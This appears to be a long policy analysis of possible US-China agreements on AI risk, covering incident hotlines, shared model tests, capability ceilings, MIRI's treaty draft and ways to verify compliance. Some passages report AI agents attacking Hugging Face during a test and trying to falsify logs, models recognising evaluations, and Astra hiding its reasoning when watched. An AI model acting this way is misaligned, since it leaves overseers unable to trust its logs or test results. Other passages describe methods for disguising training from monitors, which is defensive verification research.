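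It is hard to say where a red line for AI would be, because AI improves through a long series of models and no single one is as distinct an event as a missile launch. A limit on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would soon be out of date, because training keeps getting more efficient and a smaller run could later produce an equally capable model. A limit on AI that improves AI would be even harder to define, because laboratories already use their models for research.

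Hidden projects are a second problem for deterrence, since a government cannot threaten a project it has not found. The biggest data centres are hard to conceal, but satellites cannot photograph better training methods, and laboratories already keep some models unreleased. The threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to hide more of their work. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear weapons effort in secret, and some historians think the attack contributed to the expansion. Destroying a data centre might also achieve little if copies of the model survived elsewhere.

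The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Unlike Iraq, the United States and China have nuclear weapons. A government that discovered tampering in a major laboratory might not know who was responsible or whether worse was coming. It might also mistake an accident for an attack. According to Reuters reporting cited by VOA, the nearly 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a safety exercise and tried to falsify the logs. If they had done the same to a Chinese laboratory, Beijing could easily have taken it for sabotage.

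Supporters of deterrence can answer that the danger exists whether or not anyone names it, and that clear warnings would reduce it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended that states spell out how they would respond to a threatening project, build data centres away from cities and consider inspections. These precautions would work best if the United States and China agreed on them in advance, so deterrence needs some of the negotiation it was meant to replace.

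### What a lead cannot protect against

People who want limits reply that being ahead helps against a rival but not against a system that nobody controls. If an advanced AI system escaped from a laboratory in California, it would not matter that the best Chinese model was nine months behind. A larger lead would make the accident more likely to happen in the United States first. The lead could still improve safety if American developers used it to slow down and test their systems, as Amodei wants, but Trump's policy is to use it for growth.

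Each side's fear of the other could also be a reason to bargain. Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, warned in September that powerful American models could find software weaknesses on a large scale and endanger Chinese infrastructure, according to KPBS. Days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models. A column in the American outlet Townhall argued in May that "mutual threat is the foundation that holds strong even when there is no trust". UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew a similar lesson from the Cold War, saying that rivals had realized they had to manage shared existential risks.

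This argument is stronger for some agreements than for others. Chen mostly fears what hostile people would do with American AI, and the American agencies fear theft. Neither fear is evidence that Chen or the agencies would accept limits on their own country's laboratories. But both governments have the same reason to want protection from cyberattacks by criminals and runaway agents, because such attacks could hit either country and neither gains from them.

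### What officials say they would accept

Officials on both sides have accepted more than their public quarrel suggests, though nearly all of it is talk and notification.

| Measure | American officials | Chinese officials |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on risk | Accept | Accept |
| Incident channel | Accept | Accept |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent expects it | No published commitment |
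| Rules for all countries | Trump refuses | Foreign Minister Wang Yi wants to discuss them |
| Slower development | Trump refuses | No offer; the Foreign Ministry criticised the calls |
| Advanced chips for China | Bessent says restrictions will stay | The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures |

Two of these positions leave room for interpretation. According to Xinhua, Wang told American visitors in October that the two countries should "not only guard against risks but also engage in cooperation". He linked the rules he wants to common prosperity as well as security, but did not say whether they would limit what Chinese laboratories may build. Trump's refusals concern "globalist" rules. After the May summit he said that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", according to ORF Middle East, which also quoted Bessent as saying that the United States could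 hold such talks because "we are in the lead".

Bessent's remark suggests that American willingness to talk could weaken if the lead disappeared. China might also become less willing if it suspected that the American proposals were meant to hold it back. Before the September summit, a Sky News reporter asked Guo whether Beijing thought the proposals were sincere or an attempt to curtail China's rise in AI. He referred the question to the "competent authorities", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript.

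## What a framework might contain

A channel for communicating about AI incidents would be less demanding for Washington and Beijing than almost anything else they could put in a framework, and both have already promised one. Common tests for new models would require more, because each government would have to supervise its own companies. Limits on what models can do and on the computing power used to train them would also require both countries to give up some progress.

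### Notice of accidents and attacks

A warning line needs a rule for when to call, and the specialists who spoke to VOA had different rules in mind. Paul Triolo gave the example of an AI agent that breaks into websites, which would make the rule depend on what the system did. Kyle Chan of Brookings focused on the damage, and expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital.

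California's 2025 law on the largest AI developers, SB 53, already uses a numerical test for harm. It focuses on "catastrophic" risks, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) summarised as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. If Washington and Beijing adopted that threshold, it would almost certainly exclude both the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and the breach of the Australian government's health data portal. Yet in both cases an AI system did something nobody had authorised, and a government would want to hear about that while the damage was still small. A trigger based on conduct would catch such cases, but it would also lead to many more calls about minor break-ins.

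Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separated accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. After an accident, the government whose laboratory lost control would have to admit it and explain how to block the system. After an attack, the caller may be the victim, who wants to know whether the other government was behind it. Sisson wanted both leaders told quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Technical staff could handle other incidents, and Triolo suggested placing them in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. The most likely American host is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates advanced models.

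Neither government can share information that its companies withhold. SB 53 requires the largest developers to report their most critical safety incidents, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, but it is a state law, and the federal government would be the one to notify Beijing. At the federal level, the duty exists only in bills. One of them, H.R. 9917, would give companies 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That is fast enough to support an inquiry but far too slow for a warning. The bill also excludes incidents that happen during structured testing, and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but as written it would probably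 not have covered that attack, which began inside a test with a model OpenAI had not released.

Triolo thought the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. One solution is to share only what the other side needs to defend itself. A hospital's engineers, for example, need the network addresses the agent came from, the accounts it used and a way to lock it out, but not the model's name or an explanation of how its safeguards failed. Other laboratories would learn most from that explanation, though, and a government guarding its companies' secrets would probably withhold it.

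In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed an AI crisis hotline with Beijing modelled on the Cold War hotline to Moscow, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*. She also proposed that allies share information about serious incidents among themselves.

A hotline is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A line between technical staff who exchange routine messages every week might work better, because answering it would carry no political meaning, but it would not make an accident less likely.

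### Common tests

On 22 September, the week of Xi's visit to Washington, Representative Sam Liccardo of California announced a bill that, according to the headline, would move the United States and China beyond the "Red Phone", Targeted News Service reported. Neither Liccardo nor his co-sponsor, Kevin Kiley, an independent, belongs to the president's party.

IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China* describes a bill that would remove legal barriers to discussions between American and Chinese specialists in AI safety, within narrow limits. The State Department, with other agencies, would have to seek binding safeguards on how companies test models, admit auditors, disclose information and report incidents. The negotiators would also have to work out how to verify compliance and set up a government hotline. The negotiations would concentrate on loss of human control, systems that fail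 to follow their intended purposes, major cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. CAISI would get $100 million to bring specialists together on common standards, and Congress would get monthly reports on the talks.

A framework might require each government to make its companies test new models against shared standards, admit outside auditors and give the other side some proof that they had done so. Companies would lose control over their release dates whenever a model failed. Each country would also learn about some weaknesses in the other's best systems.

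Liccardo argues that the specialists should start now because political leaders need common measurements before they can usefully negotiate. The day after he announced the bill, Cantwell and 16 other senators wrote to Trump asking for a formal US-China agreement. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, their letter asked for standards for testing, oversight of models, human control of autonomous systems, and technology to verify whatever the two sides agreed. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Liccardo thinks disclosure and third-party auditing already appeal to both large developers and safety advocates, but that he hadn't yet seen a serious AI bill come to the House floor. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January will lapse, though the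 new Democratic majority in the House may be more receptive to Liccardo's.

The bill's secrecy rules would make it hard for governments to exchange tests, because participants could not share proprietary technology, sensitive security information, or anything that would help with distillation. A good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons is close to a list of what a weapon-maker needs to know, so American officials could hardly give it to Chinese ones. A developer that had the questions in advance could also train its model to pass. Negotiators can partly avoid both problems by agreeing on how hard testers must try to draw out a dangerous answer, how many specialists must check the results, and what score should block a release. Each country would then write its own questions.

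Models may also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects them to become more aware of evaluations as they get stronger, which would make a pass less reassuring with each generation. An audit that also examined how a company had used its model, including internally, would be harder to fool than a scheduled test.

Testing can cause harm, as it did in the Hugging Face attack, so the common standard would have to cover how to contain a model during a test. The senators made a similar point when they complained of "unregulated testing".

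Some politicians who reject any slowdown would accept a requirement that AI systems can be switched off. Representatives Brett Guthrie, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both took this position in October, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Lieu's bill, H.R. 9917, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after an incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A shutdown commitment between governments would complement the incident channel, since a warning is more useful if the sender can also stop the agent. Open-weight models would be a gap, because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

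### Ceilings on capability

A capability ceiling would bar developers from building models beyond an agreed level until they could show adequate safeguards. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed one in *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people superintelligence could become. They argued that even a perfectly obedient system might escape control if it went far beyond human understanding. The limits would rise as safeguards improved, and the test for passing the first would be whether people can still follow what the models are doing (monitorability).

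To measure the level, OpenAI wants to use perplexity together with other evaluations. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Give it text it hasn't seen, and let pᵢ be the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next at position i. Over N tokens,

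loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that predicts better has a lower loss and a lower perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki reported the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

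If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 percent (e^−0.99). A loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47 percent, and 0.70 to 50 percent. A ceiling would therefore have to distinguish between very close scores, and Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

He nonetheless prefers perplexity to ordinary benchmarks, which become less useful as models master them. Perplexity also measures the results of research whether people or machines did it. This matters to him because he thinks AI could produce a rapid series of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, too fast for work on monitoring to keep up. He wants developers to promise not to cross a shared limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models by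 reading their written reasoning.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered OpenAI's initiative on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the losses of Anthropic's own models, offered to work on shared measures, and explained why loss would make a poor limit by itself, mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving as they wish. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reported his comparison of the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on the capability index Anthropic uses.

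| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ceiling at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was the more capable of the two.

Kaplan also thinks a developer could cheat by changing how it trains, so that its loss looks worse but the finished model is no weaker, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier stage. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan's figures offer some support for his view. Among recent Claude models, those with larger pretrained models scored lower on automated tests for misbehaviour, from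 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He cautions that the larger models are also better at noticing that they are being tested.

Pachocki had already conceded much of this. He acknowledged that perplexity does not count reasoning and is hard to compare across laboratories that use different data, and he proposed combining it with other measurements. So the two scientists differ mainly over where dangerous new abilities come from. The evidence from 2023 to late 2025 favours Kaplan. Zvi observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages. Since GPT-5.3, however, loss has fallen steeply again, and OpenAI's most striking results have accompanied that fall. A ceiling based on only one stage would have missed the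 progress in one of these periods.

Perplexity has an advantage over counting FLOP because it reflects improvements in efficiency. A company that finds a more efficient pretraining method can train a model with lower perplexity using the same number of FLOP. One researcher Zvi quoted preferred perplexity to compute for pacing for this reason.

Kaplan would replace the single number with several checks. Developers would measure finished models, test directly whether a model can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up AI research. They would also wait for a period before using a new model to build its successor, and outside auditors would work inside the companies. These checks would be harder to game than a single number, but also harder to write into a treaty.

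Both proposals are addressed to companies. A government that adopted either would give up some of its country's progress at the frontier and would have to make its laboratories disclose figures they now keep private. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) noted that OpenAI's text does not say how the limits would be enforced or what part governments would play. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published scores. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Pachocki had not specified the milestone or who would verify it. Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He and Pachocki had earlier called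 for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, so OpenAI seems to expect governments to be involved eventually.

There is evidence that a laboratory can pause work temporarily without a rule requiring it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks. OpenAI cites its pause in arguing for common standards, because it could not tell whether its rivals were being as careful.

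A ceiling would probably divide Washington and Beijing more sharply than it divides the two companies. American developers would reach it first and Chinese developers could then catch up, so the United States would be giving up its lead. Measurement would also be easier for the Americans, who could download China's open-weight models and score them, while Chinese officials would have to trust American companies' numbers or gain access to closed models. A neutral institution with its own secret collection of text could solve part of that problem if both sides let it run their unreleased models.

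### Limits on training

A training limit caps the computing power used to train a model, regardless of the model's abilities. The strictest detailed proposal is MIRI's draft for an agreement led by the United States and China. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has the same main thresholds and spells out many of the definitions. *A Tentative Draft* describes its numbers as guesses that need more study.

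The table gives the rules for each size of run, with the time that 16 H100 chips would need to complete it.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No notice or approval | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden | More than ten weeks |
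| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | More than two years |

Any group of chips larger than 16 H100s would count as a "covered cluster." Each country would have 120 days to find every covered cluster, register it and move it to a site that inspectors can visit. Groups of 16 or fewer could stay where they are. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. But a university with three standard eight-chip servers in one building would have to register them.

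An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. The treaty text counts every 8-bit operation in full, so the higher speed applies. If the chips do useful work half the time, the 16-chip cluster performs 16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A run of 10²² FLOP would take 625,000 seconds, or just over seven days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a hundred times as long, about 723 days.

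MIRI seems to have chosen the cluster limit to protect the ban on the largest runs. An unregistered cluster of legal size would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and the resulting model would be outdated by then. The same cluster could cross the approval threshold within a week, so the duty to report medium-sized runs would depend on honesty and on inspectors' other methods. The 10²³ FLOP limit on further training looks like the weak point, because the cluster could exceed it in about 72 days and further training is how developers turn a text predictor into a capable agent. Halving the cluster limit to eight chips, the level the book treats as clearly safe, would double all these times but bring every owner of more than one standard server under inspection.

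An evader might also split the work among several small sites. Ten unregistered clusters that cooperated perfectly would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in ten weeks. Under the treaty text, chips that work together count as one cluster, so this would be a violation, but it would be much harder to find than a large data centre.

MIRI set its thresholds low on purpose. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and that guessing too high would be far worse than guessing too low. MIRI's ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would cover a training run the size of the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. California's law starts at 10²⁶, a hundred times higher. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, so a ban at California's threshold would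 have stopped few of them. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve.

For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty text requires the government responsible to submit all the training code and give a new international agency supervised access to the data. The run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, but the agency could extend its review indefinitely. It could also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. The agency's council could make exceptions by a two-thirds vote for safety research, medicine or self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone who exceeded the limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove intent, but a weather service that exceeded its limit would also be suspected of the treaty's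 most serious offence.

Existing models could stay in use, which is the draft's main concession to business. But any training of a pre-treaty model would count as further training, so a company would need an exception before it could repair a dangerous flaw with a run above 10²³ FLOP.

MIRI would also restrict research, because better algorithms can make up for having fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. With another advance of that size, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match an earlier run of 7.2 × 10²⁴, more than DeepSeek-R1 used. The draft would forbid work on more capable general models and on ways to defeat inspection, but allow narrow uses. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.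 Governments would monitor them through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, and inspectors would look for unapproved methods in permitted training runs.

The list of what a state gives up is long, and Scher and colleagues are open about it. The United States would surrender its lead, inspections could leak secrets, companies and markets would lose money, and everyone would forgo the benefits of better AI, possibly for decades. The restrictions would end only when conditions were safe, which might mean that researchers had solved alignment problems reliably for years. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.)

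Critics ask why a short pause would not be enough, perhaps with AI systems doing the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be unable to solve the safety problem, and that stronger systems might solve it but would be dangerous to rely on. They accept that a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially, but they prefer to prepare for a long halt because governments can always end it early.

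Another objection is that tracking chips and researchers would give governments tools for repression. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, and propose narrow authority and control shared by several countries. They consider the present course worse because it might let one to ten people control a superintelligence. Their argument is persuasive only to readers who think superintelligence is near, because those who expect it in fifty years would see the surveillance begin decades before the danger.

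The plan has almost no support in Washington. Guthrie said in October that a global pause would be hard to enforce and that "China's not going to stop". Lieu, who wants far stricter rules for companies than Guthrie's party does, also ruled out a slowdown. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to agree, and propose reaching the full agreement in stages.

### How the limits would be enforced

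MIRI's two texts put different countries in charge of enforcement. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China govern together and each has a veto. The book's version gives 15 countries one vote each on an executive council: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that all the parties elect. A simple majority could order an inspection at short notice, so the United States alone could neither block an inspection of an American data centre nor force one in China. Neither government seems likely to prefer that arrangement.

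A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain, which is quick by diplomatic standards but leaves time for a large training run. Under the assumptions used for the small cluster, a data centre with 100,000 H100s performs 10²⁰ operations a second. It would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and could complete a run of about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in five days. The procedure can therefore work only if inspectors are already watching the big sites, or can at least verify afterwards that a forbidden model no longer exists.

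If the explanation failed, other members could take "Protective Actions", ranging from measures such as sanctions to force. Non-members would be exposed too, because the treaty would deny them AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Supporters can say that sabotage and air strikes are already possible without a treaty, and that a required exchange of questions and answers might prevent an attack based on a mistake. Opponents can answer that the treaty would make such attacks look lawful. The threat would also be least believable against a nuclear-armed member, and the two founders are the countries most able to break the rules.

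A member could leave on 12 months' notice, four times as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. The other members would have a year to negotiate, apply pressure or prepare to resume their own programs. A government that still had its data centres could be training at the old frontier within weeks of leaving, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips makes this possible. If members destroyed the chips and dismantled the factories, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. But the world would lose the AI services it already uses, and MIRI's draft keeps the chips largely for that reason.

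## Whether compliance could be checked

Supporters and opponents of a slowdown disagree first about whether one government could catch the other cheating. David Sacks rejects a slowdown partly because he thinks Washington could not verify Beijing's promises, while MIRI's plan depends on inspectors finding nearly every large group of AI chips. Engineers have begun testing ways to check compliance, mostly on single chips and in simulations.

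Each kind of promise needs different evidence. If one government promises to report incidents, the other has to be able to detect incidents that go unreported. If it promises honest tests, the other has to know that the tested model is the one in use and that it did not behave better during testing than it does in use. Checking a training limit requires knowing where the chips are and what they are computing, and checking a research ban requires knowing what thousands of people are working on.

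### Incidents and military decisions

The incident channel gives neither side anything to check yet. It was not operational in mid-November, and the two governments relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters reporting in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Once the channel works, the best evidence of a missing report will usually be in the victim's network. If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital, Chinese investigators could compare the break-in with the warnings they had received. An accident that never left the laboratory would be much harder to discover, because only the company's records and staff could reveal it. A foreign government would depend on whistleblowers, or on a law in the company's own country that made it report to a regulator there. With the company's logs, the foreign government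 could settle more cases, but it would also learn how the company's safeguards had failed.

Udinmwen pointed out that the Shenzhen understanding on human control of military decisions has no procedure for checking compliance. Writing one would be hard. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) contrasted AI with two Soviet missiles, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, whose first stages were identical. Inspectors told them apart by their neutron readings. A model's weights give no comparable outward sign of whether it would escalate a conflict or ignore an order.

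### Honest tests

A company could pass its safety tests with one model and then serve the public another. Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare have built a prototype, FlashProve, that could detect this. The company being checked first publishes a cryptographic commitment to a model, which works like a fingerprint of its weights. For any reply the model generates, the company can then prove that it came from that model without revealing the weights.

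The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reported that a proof for 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to verify. Producing proofs took about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

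Proving every reply would therefore cost too much, but the company could afford to prove a random sample. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7 percent to its computing bill (72 ÷ 1,000). If the company had used a different model for 1 percent of its replies, 300 random checks would have about a 95 percent chance of detecting this (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), provided the company could not predict which replies the inspector would choose. Anthropic says such proofs could help to verify "compliance with AI pacing requirements", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). The proofs would not reveal a model that the company used only internally.

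They also would not show that the model behaved naturally during its tests. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, the people who tested OpenAI's Astra found that it recognised a test around half the time. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe. An American inspector in a Chinese laboratory would have the same trouble, even if the laboratory hid nothing.

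Long-term access to a laboratory would help evaluators check compliance, because they could see how staff use a model outside formal tests. China's rules already let regulators inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI services to the public. But the rules don't give independent evaluators a continuing role inside laboratories, according to the analyst Poe Zhao's article *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* in The Indian Express. Beijing would have to create that role before it could offer to share it with the Americans.

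### Finding the chips

Inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about. Sales records are the natural place to start, since so few companies make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI to show how many chips such records can account for. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch could identify which companies owned 15.7 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. If those were all as fast as an H100, they could fill 100 secret data centres of 10,000 chips each.

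Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch had located the data centres for only about 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. Chips also move after they are sold. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reported in November that Trump had ordered his third crackdown of the year on companies suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China illegally. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, found that Chinese companies also get around chip controls by renting computing power, so a record of a chip's original buyer would not show who was using it.

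As Fudan University noted, members of Congress proposed the Chip Security Act in 2025 to make export-controlled chips report their location. That would help curb smuggling, but China distrusts such features. Beijing rebuked Nvidia that year after American lawmakers suggested tracking chips and disabling them remotely. Complete sales records would also expose how much computing power each company and ministry had, which both governments treat as sensitive.

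Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the researcher Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

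The table compares how easily a satellite could find a secret site with how quickly the site could break a limit. It uses MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and the loosest ban among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, 10²⁷ FLOP. Like the earlier calculation for a small cluster, it assumes that each H100 does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second on 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, breaking a limit would take two to three times as long.

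| H100s at the site | What it looks like from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | More than 300 years |
| 1,000 | A building with chillers like a hospital's or hotel's | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | A site drawing about 100 megawatts | Under 3 hours | 4 months |

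The chips needed to break MIRI's limit within four months could fit in a container in a car park, while breaking the looser limit in the same time would take one of the largest data centres in the world. The stricter limit is therefore harder to verify. To address this, MIRI proposes registering every group of more than 16 chips, so its plan relies much more on ownership records than on satellites.

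Electricity records are of limited help in finding data centres. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States alone has 137 identified cryptocurrency mining sites. By one estimate the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and at least 10,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Utilities would also have to cooperate, and a government running a secret project could prevent that.

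Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out if a state tries to conceal them, though sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Informers might reveal a site that satellites miss. A large data centre needs builders, electricians and operators, any of whom could talk, while one housed in a container needs only a few trusted people. Rewarding and protecting whistleblowers costs little and exposes few secrets beyond the violation itself, but whistleblowing is much riskier in a police state than in California.

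Tracking new chips should be easier, because TSMC, which makes most of them, also does most of the advanced packaging that joins the parts of an AI chip together. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If that worked, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, and any they missed would slowly become outdated.

### Watching the chips that inspectors know about

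Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can cut the power, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as a reliable last resort. But few governments would sign an agreement that kept their data centres shut down. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (1 December 2026) that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres, and that better tools would let them reopen. Those tools would have to distinguish training models from running finished ones to answer requests, which is called inference.

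For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded the current ten million times a second, in five-second samples, while the chip ran 17 open-weight models and 25 other kinds of work. Software trained on the recordings sorted training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Training stood out mainly because the chip draws current differently while it updates the model's weights.

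The researchers also tried to disguise training in four ways, testing the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the training in three cases. The fourth disguise mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a light form of further training that adjusts only a small part of the model. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model, and rose to 98 percent or more after the researchers added a rule for the short dip in power during an update. They wrote that rule after studying the disguise, so a new disguise might succeed at first. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

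The experiment covered one chip and models of at most 21 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier systems. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used electrical current measurements from the same type of chip to check whether a chip was doing the work its operator had declared.

Measuring power with a clamp on every chip would require thousands of devices in each data centre. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether one meter at the building's power supply could detect training instead. In a large training run, all the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. That rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so the researchers used a method from sonar for tracking a drifting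 signal.

In simulations, the metering method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. Of eight ways to hide training, only drastically varying the amount of work in each step worked well. At its strongest, this hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 percent of these runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

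Hiding this way nearly doubled the computing power needed for the same result, and in the worst case multiplied it by 3.7. If software progress cuts the computing needed to a third each year, a cheat could make up the difference in about seven to fourteen months. With 1,000 data centres under watch, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent a day would produce about one false accusation every day. Other work with a regular rhythm would add more. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real data centre.

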